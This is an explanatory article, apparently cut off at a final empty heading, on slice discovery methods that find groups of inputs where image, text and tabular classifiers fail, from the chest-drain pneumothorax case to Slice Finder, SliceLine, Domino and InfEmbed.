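# Slice discovery methods: automatically finding where image and text classifiers fail

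## Why average accuracy hides systematic errors

Slice discovery methods are algorithms that search for groups of inputs on which a machine-learning model does badly, without needing a list of suspected groups. Researchers developed them mainly for classifiers, which assign each input, such as a photograph, an X-ray, or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of categories. A developer trains a classifier on labeled examples and then tests it on other labeled examples that were kept out of training, called a held-out test set. The result is usually a single number, the share of test examples that the classifier gets right. A classifier can get most test examples right and still fail repeatedly on one recognizable kind of input.

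A slice is a subset of the data whose members share an attribute, such as photographs of vintage cars or X-rays from one type of scanner. An error slice is a slice on which the model does much worse than on the rest of the data. Some papers call this a "blindspot".

An error slice can escape notice because a small slice has little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 images, and a classifier is right on half of a 400-image slice and on 96.9% of the other 9,600 images. It makes 200 mistakes inside the slice and about 298 outside it, so its overall accuracy is still 95%. If a slice makes up a fraction p of the data, overall accuracy equals p × (accuracy on the slice) + (1 − p) × (accuracy on the rest). Here p is 0.04, so accuracy on the slice can change overall accuracy by at most four percentage points. If the classifier got all 400 images wrong, it would still score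 93%. A larger test set with the same proportions would have the same problem.

### The chest-drain case

The best-known real example comes from radiology. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which can be fatal if untreated. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the trapped air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a classifier trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. On pneumothorax (collapsed lung), the classifier had an AUC of 0.87, in line with published results. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one;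 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A radiologist reviewed the classifier's mistakes and noticed that X-rays without a chest drain were unusually common among the pneumothorax cases it had missed. To check this, a radiologist on the team labeled the pneumothorax images in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

The pneumothorax classifier's AUC was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Its positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. The overall AUC stayed high because 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set contained a drain. The classifier had learned to treat the drain, a sign of treatment, as evidence of disease. This failure is especially harmful because a visible drain means a doctor has already found the problem, so the patients who could benefit from an automatic warning are the ones without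 drains.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledged that part of the gap may reflect harder images rather than the shortcut, because untreated pneumothoraces are often small and radiologists commonly miss them too. Later work makes it difficult to attribute the whole gap to hard images, though. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), pneumothorax classifiers performed significantly differently on men and women under the natural distribution of drains, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers gave both groups the same proportion of drains.

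Other models show the same pattern. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), a newly trained classifier reached an AUC of 0.81 overall, 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models of a more recent type, trained on X-rays together with written reports. Five did better on images with drains, and the sixth was barely better than chance on most conditions.

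Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) report one exception in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* They tested a commercial system trained on labels for 124 findings, including chest drains. Its AUC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981, and it did no worse on patients without drains. The lead author worked for the system's maker, the test images came from the same population as the training images, and only 65 ordinary pneumothoraces in the test set lacked a drain. Still, the result fits the obvious explanation that a model trained to report drains as a separate finding is less likely to confuse them with the disease.

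### Hidden stratification

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named the general problem hidden stratification, meaning that a dataset contains unrecognized subsets that affect a model's training, its measured performance and patient outcomes. They traced it to labels that are too coarse. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers solid and subsolid tumors, as well as central and peripheral ones, and researchers can't score these types separately if the test set records only that label. Medical imaging researchers still use the term this way, for instance in *Beyond Metadata* (2026).

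Unequal performance is easy to measure once somebody has recorded the relevant attribute. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial gender classifiers on photographs with known skin type and gender. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) found two models that detected none of 432 pneumothoraces, although one of the two detected 64% of the cases of another lung finding. That failure is visible when the scores are broken down by diagnosis, which the dataset records. The errors in CXR14 were hidden because the dataset had no column for chest drains, so nobody could have broken down the scores that way.

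Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described three ways to find such subsets. First, an expert can write a fuller list of subclasses in advance and label the test data with them, but this is expensive and finds only problems the expert thought of. Second, an expert can look for patterns in the model's mistakes. The chest drain problem was found this way, but the method depends on someone noticing the pattern. Third, an algorithm can propose the groups.

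Their first attempt used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent inputs, arranged so that similar inputs get nearby lists. The inner layers of a neural network produce one for every image they process. The team split the pneumothorax images into clusters of nearby embeddings and compared error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so the clustering roughly matched the radiologist's discovery. On MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the same procedure separated almost nothing. In both cases the researchers already knew which subsets they hoped to see.

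### The formal problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, turned the search into a defined task. (Domino is also the name of their slice discovery method, which fits a mixture model to embeddings, labels and predictions.) The task has two inputs:

- a trained classifier *h*, which maps an input *X* to a predicted label;
- a labeled dataset of *n* pairs (*x*, *y*), drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

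A slice discovery method outputs a set of slicing functions. Each function ψ takes an input and its true label and returns 1 if the example belongs to the slice and 0 otherwise. For the chest-drain case, ψ would return 1 for X-rays that show a collapsed lung and no drain. Because ψ needs the true label, it can divide up a labeled test set but cannot by itself flag a new patient whose diagnosis is unknown.

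The definition assumes that certain true slices exist, each corresponding to a concept that an expert in the field would recognize. Write *S* = 1 for membership in such a slice and ℓ for a measure of performance on which higher is better, such as accuracy. The classifier underperforms on the slice if

E[ℓ(*h*(*X*), *Y*) | *S* = 1] < E[ℓ(*h*(*X*), *Y*) | *S* = 0] − ε.

In words, average performance is lower inside the slice than outside it by more than a margin ε. The margin depends on the application. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it at ten percentage points of accuracy in their experiments, and the 46.9-point gap for the slice of 400 images above exceeds this margin. A method succeeds if, for every true slice, at least one of its slicing functions picks out mostly members of that slice. The full list of true slices is known only in constructed benchmarks, so a developer who runs a method on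 a real classifier can't check this condition.

### Underperformance and coherence

The definition requires that the model do badly on the slice and that the slice be coherent, meaning that its members share a concept that a person can understand. Either requirement is trivial to satisfy without the other.

Collecting every image the classifier got wrong would meet the first condition alone. Accuracy on that set is zero, the lowest possible, but the developer learns only that the classifier makes mistakes. In the example of 10,000 images, the set would contain 498 images, with the 200 from the slice mixed in among 298 unrelated ones. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues give a real example in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*. They tested how well ResNet18, a standard image classifier, distinguished cars from other objects in 50,000 photographs. The AUC was 99.77%, and the 155 errors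 showed no obvious pattern, though several were pictures of cars with the wrong label. Domino found groups such as car interiors, racecars and police vehicles, as well as one group whose members seemed to have nothing in common.

Coherent groups on which the classifier does not underperform are just as easy to find. For example, sorting photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes gives two groups that anyone can understand, but the classifier may do equally well on both.

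Any division of the data will produce some groups with below-average accuracy, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested whether accuracy varies more between meaningful groups than between arbitrary ones. They used CIFAR-100, a benchmark of 60,000 small images in 20 broad categories of five subclasses each, and trained a classifier on the broad categories only. In the worst cases, accuracy on a subclass was more than 30 points below accuracy on its category. When they shuffled the subclass labels within each category to make the groups arbitrary, the variance in accuracy between groups fell by 66% on average, which indicates that errors were concentrated in certain subclasses more than chance would explain.

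Coherence is the harder requirement to define because it depends on what a person can understand. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) observed that the field had no proper measure of coherence that worked without predefined slice labels, and proposed one based on the geometry of the data. Some of the slices a method returns are noise, so *CB-SLICE* (2026) ranks them with a score that combines both requirements. The score favors slices whose members lie close together in embedding space and on which the classifier makes the same kind of mistake.

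### Where error slices come from

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed published failures and sorted them into three types by cause: rare slices, correlation slices and noisy-label slices.

A rare slice is one with few training examples. Training usually minimizes the average penalty for wrong predictions, and a slice with 1% of the examples has little influence on that average. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues removed three quarters of the dolphin images from the CIFAR-100 training data. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some data distributions, accuracy on a rare subclass under standard training approaches zero as the subclass gets rarer, even though a good classifier exists.

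A correlation slice arises when a feature tends to accompany the correct label and the model uses that feature as a shortcut. The model then tends to fail on examples that break the pattern. A pneumothorax classifier that relies on chest drains, for example, tends to miss collapsed lungs without drains and flag healthy lungs with them. Eyuboglu and colleagues deliberately produced this effect by training a necktie classifier on celebrity photographs selected so that neckties and eyeglasses were strongly correlated. The classifier was correct for 99.1% of people without ties overall, but for only about half of those who wore glasses.

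In a noisy-label slice, the labels are wrong more often than elsewhere. Annotators may disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, or may not recognize street signs from another country. In the MURA collection, radiologists originally labeled only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease as abnormal, compared with 92% of fractures. A classifier trained on those labels had an AUC of 0.76 on degenerative joint disease and 0.91 overall.

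Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also counted a cause outside these three types, features that are hard to see, and their MURA results support it. Although implanted metal was rarer in the data than fractures and less accurately labeled, the classifier detected it far better, presumably because metal is so conspicuous on an X-ray. Sohoni and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the subclasses can close a gap caused by imbalance by changing the training objective, but no classifier can do better on an inherently hard subclass than the images allow. Real slices also combine causes. X-rays without drains were a minority of the pneumothorax cases, lacked the cue the model used as a shortcut, and tended to show smaller collapses.

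Most slice discovery methods for images and text compute an embedding for every input, then group inputs that have similar embeddings and on which the classifier often fails. Some also describe each group in words, so that a person can judge what its members have in common.

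## Searching combinations of recorded attributes

Slice discovery is easiest when the data is a table whose columns record attributes such as age, country or occupation. A slice is then a combination of recorded values, such as "country = Germany and sex = male", which is already a readable description. But ten attributes with five possible values each allow about 60 million combinations, and some of those will have high error rates by chance.

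### Slice Finder

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) presented a search method called Slice Finder in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*. Their running example is a classifier that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured its performance by log loss, which rises as the classifier gives less probability to the correct answer. The average loss was 0.35 over 30,000 people, but 0.41 for men, 0.22 for women and 0.56 for the 400 people with doctorates.

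Slice Finder compares each slice with the rest of the data by computing an effect size:

effect size = √2 × (loss on the slice − loss on the rest) / √(variance of losses in the slice + variance in the rest)

An effect size of 1 means that the two groups' losses differ by one standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The user sets a threshold *T*, and the search ignores slices whose effect size is below it. The classifier had a higher loss on people in professional occupations than on men (0.45 against 0.41), but the effect size was smaller (0.18 against 0.28). This is because men are compared with women, on whom the classifier does unusually well.

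The combinations form a lattice, a hierarchy with the whole dataset at the top, slices with one condition below it, slices with two conditions below those, and so on. Slice Finder works down the lattice one level at a time:

1. Before the search, it divides numeric columns into ranges. If a column has too many distinct values, it keeps the most frequent ones and pools the others.
2. It computes the effect size of every slice with one condition.
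3. It sorts the slices that reach *T* by size, largest first, and checks each with Welch's t-test, which estimates whether chance alone could explain the difference in average loss.
4. It reports the slices that pass. To each slice that failed either check it adds one more condition, skipping any combination that falls inside a slice it has already reported.
5. It repeats the checks on the new, narrower slices, and stops when it has found as many slices as the user asked for or has none left to examine.

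Running so many tests makes false alarms likely. At the usual 5% significance level, eight independent tests on slices where nothing is wrong have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and a search may run thousands of tests. Slice Finder controls this with alpha-investing, which treats the tolerated error rate as a budget. Each test uses some of the budget and each significant result adds some back, so the number of tests doesn't have to be set in advance. The procedure limits the ratio of expected false discoveries to expected total discoveries. Slice Finder uses its whole budget on each test in turn, on the assumption that the large slices it tests first are the most likely to be real.

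Chung and colleagues tested the lattice search on slices they planted by picking slices at random and flipping each label inside them with 50% probability. The search recovered these slices more accurately than a decision tree, which divides the data into groups that do not overlap and so can return at most one of two overlapping slices. Ordinary clustering did much worse than either, and the clusters it found in real data had effect sizes close to zero on average.

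On the census data, Slice Finder's top five slices were married people, husbands, wives, and two groups of 94 and 67 people, each made up of people who reported the same exact amount of capital gains. The first three slices contain largely the same people. The two tiny groups ranked this high because Slice Finder sorts slices by number of conditions before size.

### Worse subgroups inside bad ones

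Slice Finder does not search within a slice after reporting it. This keeps the output short, but the classifier may do much worse on a narrower group within the slice. *Looking for Trouble*, by Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, introduces DivExplorer, a tool that removes this restriction. It examines every combination of attributes that covers at least a chosen share of the data, including combinations that overlap, and reports how far each one's error rate diverges from the overall rate. It uses data-mining algorithms for finding items that often occur together, and typically finishes in seconds.

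The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants in the dataset who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly rated 8.8% as high-risk. This false positive rate was 15.0% for African-American men, 26.7% for those who also had more than three prior offenses, and 30.8% for those who were also between 25 and 45. The last group made up 13% of the dataset. A search that stopped at African-American men would have missed this group, whose false positive rate was about twice as high. An extra condition can also lower the rate. For African-American men with no prior offenses, it was 9.7%, close to the overall figure.

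A complete search returns a long list of near-duplicate combinations. DivExplorer shortens the list by removing any combination in which one of the conditions barely changes the result.

### Trading error against size

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, also objected that Slice Finder's stopping rule could hide the slices with the largest errors. Their method, SliceLine, gives every slice a single score and returns the slices with the highest scores above zero:

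score = α × (slice error / average error − 1) − (1 − α) × (*n* / slice size − 1)

Here *n* is the number of examples in the dataset. The first term grows as the slice's error rate rises above the average, and the second is a penalty that grows as the slice gets smaller. The weight α balances the two terms and was 0.95 in most of the experiments.

Take 10,000 images and an average error rate of 5%, which makes 500 errors. A slice of 400 images with a 50% error rate has ten times the average error and a twenty-fifth of the data:

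0.95 × (10 − 1) − 0.05 × (25 − 1) = 8.55 − 1.20 = 7.35

A slice of 40 images with a 60% error rate does worse on accuracy but gets a negative score:

0.95 × (12 − 1) − 0.05 × (250 − 1) = 10.45 − 12.45 = −2.0

SliceLine would therefore never report the smaller slice. Rearranging the formula shows that, with α at 0.95, a slice can score above zero only if it contains more than one nineteenth (about 5.3%) of all the classifier's errors, however high its own error rate is. The slice of 40 contains 24 of the 500 errors, or 4.8%.

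SliceLine would not actually score the small slice, because it also imposes a minimum size. The default is 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is larger, so here it is 100 images. Even if the classifier got all 40 images wrong, which would give a fairly high score of 5.6 under the formula, the minimum size would exclude the slice.

There is no statistical reason to leave this slice out. At the average error rate, 40 images would produce about two errors, so 24 is far more than chance would explain. If each error counts as a loss of 1, Slice Finder's effect size for the slice is about 1.46, which is very large by the usual convention. Slice Finder could still miss it, though, if it found enough larger slices first. Both methods favor large slices because fixing those improves overall accuracy most, but that preference is a poor guide when a rare failure is also dangerous.

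A user can change the settings, but the ranking is sensitive to them. At α = 0.99 the two slices score almost the same, 8.67 and 8.40. Lowering the minimum size also slows the search, more than tenfold on some of the datasets Sagadeeva and Boehm tried.

The minimum size matters so much for speed because SliceLine uses it to rule out whole branches of the lattice. Adding a condition to a slice never increases its size or its number of errors. The error rate may go up or down, but the size and error count together put a ceiling on the score of every narrower slice. Suppose an attribute value covers 150 of the 10,000 images and the classifier gets 30 of them wrong. The best possible narrower slice would have the minimum size of 100, contain all 30 errors, and score −0.2. SliceLine can therefore discard the whole branch without reading the data again. It also discards a branch when the ceiling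 is no higher than the lowest score on its current list of best slices.

This pruning lets SliceLine guarantee that it finds the highest-scoring slices, up to the depth the user sets. On a dataset of 192 million rows from the advertising company Criteo, it searched combinations of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes. Only 209 of about 75.6 million attribute values were common enough to enter the search. Pruning can also discard a group that the classifier always gets wrong, as it would in the example if all 30 errors in the discarded branch belonged to a single group of 30 images.

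Chung and colleagues had considered a weighted score and rejected it because users would struggle to set the weight when nobody knows how size should relate to loss. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, give another reason to doubt such scores. They studied the general problem of finding subgroups in which some variable is distributed unusually, and simulated one subgroup that was unusual and a larger one that was not. When the unusual subgroup had 30 examples, a common score that multiplies deviation by size ranked the larger one higher more than 20% of the time. They did not test SliceLine's formula, which penalizes small size in a different way.

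They instead drop the single score and search for the most unusual subgroup at each minimum size. For a classifier, that would mean listing the worst slice that covers at least 10% of the data, then the worst that covers at least 1%, and so on. The developer would then choose between size and severity. *Divisi* (2025) offers a similar choice through an interactive tool that lets users re-rank the subgroups.

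### When nobody recorded the attributes

These searches can find only failures that can be described using the columns of a table, so they cannot find the chest-drain problem. Most collections of images and free text have no such columns except the label that the classifier is supposed to predict.

If a dataset lacks the attributes needed for a search, another model can generate them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) used large language models to label a text dataset by any criterion a user writes down, but the user must first suspect that the criterion matters. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) generated a table of attributes for images and ran SliceLine on it.

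One method starts from an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system such as a self-driving car must work. Safety experts choose the dimensions that matter, such as a pedestrian's age or clothing color, and the possible values of each. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then assigns every image a value on each dimension. The method searches single attributes and pairs, and in most of the experiments it kept only slices whose error rate was at least 1.5 times the average.

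CLIP makes mistakes, and wrong tags mix other images into a slice and blur its error rate. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this by estimating how reliable each tag is. On driving images, for example, a person checked a sample of 60 images per attribute. Let *p*₁ be the share of tagged images that really have the attribute, and *p*₀ the share of untagged images that really lack it. If the classifier's error rates are *e*₁ on tagged images and *e*₀ on untagged ones, the corrected error rate for the attribute is

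(*e*₁ × *p*₀ − *e*₀ × (1 − *p*₁)) / (*p*₁ + *p*₀ − 1).

Suppose that 60% of the images tagged "hat" show a hat and 98% of the untagged ones do not, and that the classifier's error rate is 33% on tagged images and 4% on untagged ones. The corrected error rate for people in hats is then 53% rather than 33%. When the denominator in the correction is close to zero, the tags are almost uninformative about whether the attribute is present, and the method discards the slice as invalid.

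The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true, but measuring the relationship would take far more checking by hand. They therefore merge the slices found with corrected error rates and those found with uncorrected ones into a single list.

Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with human-made attribute labels, so they could compare their results with a search on nearly perfect data. The classifier had to recognize that each photograph showed a person, and it did so for 94.4% of them. It often mistook people in hats for objects. The method's top seven slices all involved hats and included the six worst slices from the search on human labels. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69%, the uncorrected estimate was 38%, and the corrected estimate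 was 61%. The correction also removed a misleading top slice, people with hats and pale skin, an attribute CLIP recognizes badly. For the other six slices in the top seven, the corrected estimate was too high, in one case 69% when the true rate was 51%. The researchers consider overestimates safer than underestimates.

They also ran three methods that search without predefined attributes. The top slice from Domino, the clustering method introduced earlier, contained 64% of all the classifier's errors and overlapped little with the worst slices from the human labels. This comparison favors attribute search because its reference slices use only the chosen dimensions, so a method would get no credit for finding a real failure outside them.

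The results on pedestrians are less certain because the tags were less accurate. On Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset, a published model had an error rate of about 10% on dark-skinned adults against 1.5% overall, and all five top slices involved dark skin. But only about 55% of the pedestrians CLIP tagged as dark-skinned were. On BDD100k, another driving dataset, all five top slices included the tag "not blurry", which was correct about 48% of the time. For that tag, the denominator of the correction was only about 0.19, so dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator roughly fivefold. The researchers had also removed pedestrians who appeared small in the image, partly because neither CLIP nor a person could tag them reliably, so the search could not reveal failures on distant people.

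Generated attributes make it much easier to label a dataset along the dimensions an expert lists, but the search can find a weakness only if the list includes the relevant dimension. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that methods without predefined attributes could find weaknesses along dimensions nobody thought to list.

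## Representing inputs so that similar failures lie close together

Methods that search without predefined attributes mostly rely on embeddings to judge which inputs are similar, so the choice of embedding limits which failures they can find. If X-rays with and without chest drains overlap completely in the embedding space, no clustering algorithm can separate them.

Researchers have mainly used four kinds of embedding: the classifier's own inner features, features from a general image model, features from a model trained on images paired with text, and a representation of how the training data influenced each prediction.

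### The classifier's own features

The earlier layers of a neural network classifier turn the input into a list of numbers, called the last-layer features, and a simple final rule turns those numbers into a prediction. GEORGE, a method from Sohoni and colleagues, uses these features to cluster the examples of each class separately, then uses the clusters to retrain the classifier.

They also argued that the features should reveal failures, because the classifier's prediction depends on nothing else. If two subclasses of one class, such as pneumothorax with and without a drain, have the same distribution of features, the classifier must be equally accurate on both. So if its accuracy differs, the distributions must differ too, and a larger gap in accuracy implies a clearer separation between them.

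Suppose the two subclasses are equally common, and the classifier is right on 90% of the first and 60% of the second. Sorting examples only by whether the classifier got them right partly separates the subclasses. The first subclass makes up 60% of the correct predictions (0.9 / 1.5), and the second accounts for 80% of the errors (0.4 / 0.5).

The argument guarantees only this crude separation. If the second subclass made up 6% of the class instead of half, it would account for only about 20% of the errors, and the rest would be unrelated mistakes. The features may separate the subclasses more cleanly, but clustering can still miss the difference because it follows the largest differences between examples, whatever causes them. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) drew two-dimensional maps of classifiers'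 features and looked for failures already known from earlier work. Many were visible, but some appeared as small clusters or, for frisbees without dogs or people, as scattered outliers.

GEORGE's clusters matched the weak subclasses to very different degrees. In the table below, precision is the share of the best-matching cluster that belongs to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that falls in that cluster. GEORGE reached at least the values shown in 80% of training runs for the handwritten 8s and in every run for the other subclasses.

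| Subclass | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 8s, made rare on purpose | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Water birds on land backgrounds | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Land birds on water backgrounds | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Benign skin lesions without a colored patch | about half | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Blond men in CelebA | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Blond men in CelebA, with BiT features | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 |

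Clustering the classifier's own features put most blond men in one cluster, but about 86% of that cluster was other people. Precision rose to 0.93 when Sohoni and colleagues replaced those features with embeddings from BiT, a general image model pretrained on a very large collection of images. Accuracy on the worst cluster was also closer to the classifier's true accuracy on blond men, which was 40.3%. It was 33.9% with BiT and 56.7% with the classifier's own features.

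This comparison understates how much information the classifier's features contain. On CelebA, GEORGE had reduced them to a single number, roughly how far each photograph lay on the right or wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary, and clustering on that number mostly just groups the errors together. When Plumb and colleagues mapped the features of a classifier for the same task in two dimensions, blond men were clearly visible as a region of low confidence, though the researchers already knew to look for them.

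BiT did worse than the classifier's own features on the other three datasets, and it never put the rare 8s in a cluster of their own. GEORGE also could not have chosen the better embedding automatically. It picks a representation by silhouette score, which is high when clusters are compact and far apart. BiT's score was much lower on every dataset, including CelebA, where its clusters were far better. Sohoni and colleagues note that a small set of examples with subclass labels could be used to choose the embedding, but developers can label only the subclasses they have already thought of.

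### Models trained on images and text

Domino uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text to place each image close to its own text in a shared embedding space. Eyuboglu and colleagues reasoned that text expresses the concepts people use, so distances in this space should reflect similarities that a person would recognize. With a pretrained embedding, one can also audit a classifier that returns only predictions.

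To test the idea, they kept Domino's mixture model fixed and changed only the embedding. To score each embedding, they took the discovered slice that best matched the planted slice and computed precision-at-10, the share of the discovered slice's ten top-ranked members that belong to the planted slice.

Some of the classifiers were ordinary trained networks. Others were synthetic models, whose predictions a program drew at random, with lower accuracy inside the planted slice than outside it. A trained network may have other coherent failures that a method could find instead of the planted one, while a synthetic model almost certainly has none. But a synthetic model has no inner layers, so the comparison cannot include features of its own.

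With synthetic models on photographs, CLIP reached a mean precision-at-10 of 0.570, 9 points above BiT and 23 points above the features of a network with random weights. With trained models, CLIP and BiT tied, and both beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 points. BiT is not an image–text model, so the tie suggests that broad pretraining matters more than text for trained classifiers.

The classifier's own features came much closer to matching CLIP on correlation slices than on rare or badly labeled ones. A network that uses eyeglasses as a shortcut has to represent eyeglasses, so its features contain the attribute that defines the failure. They are less likely to contain whatever distinguishes a rare or badly labeled group. Rare slices were generally the hardest to find, whichever embedding the researchers used.

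CLIP probably represents X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained their own versions for medical data. One, based on an earlier method called ConVIRT, learned from chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. With synthetic models, it scored 0.765, compared with 0.695 for BiT. With trained models, the classifier's own features again did worst on rare and noisy-label slices but were competitive on correlation slices.

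For EEG recordings of brain activity, an embedding trained with neurologists' reports scored 0.697, compared with 0.532 for the features of a seizure classifier. The comparison used only 30 planted slices, and the confidence intervals barely overlap. The first embedding was also trained partly to classify seizures, so the reports were not its only source of information.

These embeddings depend on what the text mentions. If radiologists never wrote about chest drains, training would do little to place X-rays with drains near one another. Eyuboglu and colleagues also warn that embeddings trained on web data may reflect social biases, and ask whether these biases make failures on underrepresented groups harder to find.

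### When the classifier's own features do better

Plumb and colleagues found the opposite ranking on SpotCheck, their benchmark of generated images containing simple shapes. They planted failures by mislabeling training images that contained particular combinations of visual features, such as a square and a circle. The results of Spotlight and PlaneSpot, which use the classifier's own features, depended less on which visual features defined the failure than those of Domino and Barlow, which use another model's features.

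Because the four methods also differ in how they search, the researchers reran Domino with the classifier's features in place of CLIP. The share of planted slices it found rose from 0.64 to 0.80, and the share of its output that matched no planted slice fell from 0.07 to 0.02. The original Domino did worse than Spotlight on the generated images but better on real photographs. Plumb and colleagues suggest that CLIP works better on photographs because they resemble its training data.

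SpotCheck's design also favors the classifier's own features. The trained networks were about 99% accurate outside the planted slices and almost always wrong inside them, a gap that few natural failures match. By the separability argument, this gap means the features separate the two groups almost perfectly. A network can learn to reverse its answer for a particular combination of shapes only if it represents that combination, just as it must represent a shortcut it relies on.

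The two benchmarks therefore conflict less than they first appear to. The classifier's features are good for finding patterns that it has learned to use, and an external embedding is better for finding familiar visual categories that it has largely ignored. But a developer usually has to choose between them before knowing which kind of failure is present.

All four methods were less likely to find a planted slice when its definition included whether the square was in the upper or lower part of the image. Position matters even more for models that locate objects in a scene. Zhang (2025) argues that such models need a different approach from dividing up an embedding space, because their errors can depend on individual objects and the spatial relationships between them. Zhang's method, GH-ESD, builds hypotheses about these patterns and tests statistically whether each one affects performance.

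### Grouping errors by their cause in the training data

Two images can look alike but be misclassified for different reasons. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) proposed that a coherent slice should contain errors that are "wrong for the same reason", and they looked for that reason in the training data. Their method, InfEmbed, groups test examples whose predictions depend on the training examples in similar ways.

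It builds on influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test example *z* would change if a training example *z*′ were removed and the model retrained. The estimate avoids the retraining:

influence(*z*′, *z*) = *g*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

Here *g* is the gradient, which records how the loss on an example responds to a small change in each of the model's parameters. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and describes how those responses themselves change. The method then works as follows:

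1. In principle, each test example gets a list of influences, one for every training example. With a million training examples, that would be a million numbers.
2. To avoid computing these lists, InfEmbed approximates *H*⁻¹ by a product of much smaller matrices, *M* λ⁻¹ *M*ᵀ.
3. It gives each example the embedding μ(*z*) = λ^(−1/2) *M*ᵀ *g*(*z*), which had 100 numbers in most of the experiments. Multiplying two examples' embeddings entry by entry and adding up the results (their dot product) gives the approximate influence of one on the other.
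4. It clusters the test examples' embeddings. Wang and colleagues prove that examples with nearby embeddings also have similar lists of influences.

If the calculation uses only the classifier's final layer, the similarity of two examples reduces to a simple product:

similarity = [(*y* − *p*) · (*y*′ − *p*′)] × [*x* · *x*′]

The first factor compares the examples' errors, which are the differences between *y* and *p*, where *y* holds a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and *p* holds the predicted probabilities. The second compares their last-layer features, *x* and *x*′. For example, if two X-rays show a collapsed lung and a two-class model gives that diagnosis probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the first factor is 0.9 × 0.8 + (−0.9) × (−0.8) = 1.44. If the model had given the second X-ray a probability of 0.95, the factor would be 0.09. Similar features therefore count for much more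 when the classifier makes the same mistake on both examples. Including earlier layers adds information that the last-layer features lack.

On the slices that Eyuboglu and colleagues planted in trained classifiers, InfEmbed beat Domino in eight of the nine combinations of data type and failure type. The largest gain was on rare slices in photographs, where InfEmbed's precision-at-10 was 0.65 and Domino's was 0.40. The exception was noisy-label slices in EEG data, where Domino scored 0.90 and InfEmbed 0.81.

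On a partial replication of SpotCheck, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted slices, against 85% for PlaneSpot, but 15% of the slices InfEmbed returned were false, compared with 7% for PlaneSpot. Replacing InfEmbed's clustering algorithm with each of two others gave discovery rates of 92% and 89%, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the embedding.

InfEmbed can also list the training examples that did most to increase the loss on a slice. Wang and colleagues tested this on X-rays used to estimate bone age, after adding a marking such as a tag or stripe to every training image from one age group. The classifier then failed on unmarked test images from that group. InfEmbed found the failure, and about 80% of the training examples it listed as most harmful had the marking.

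On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, InfEmbed found a slice that combined vine snakes with analog clocks. The harmful training images all showed clock hands, which apparently resemble thin snakes. Someone looking only at the test images might well have dismissed the slice as incoherent. InfEmbed can reveal a shared cause that is hard to see, but the user still has to work out which feature of the training images is responsible.

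The method also needs the training data and the model's parameters, which an outside auditor may not have. For the ImageNet classifier, the researchers calculated gradients for only some layers to keep the computation manageable.

*CB-SLICE* also draws on what the classifier has learned. It applies to concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-named concepts and then use them to predict the label. This makes it possible to separate slices where the model gets a concept wrong from slices where it recognizes every concept but fails on a rare combination. However, someone has to supply the concepts.

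### Adding reports and metadata to medical images

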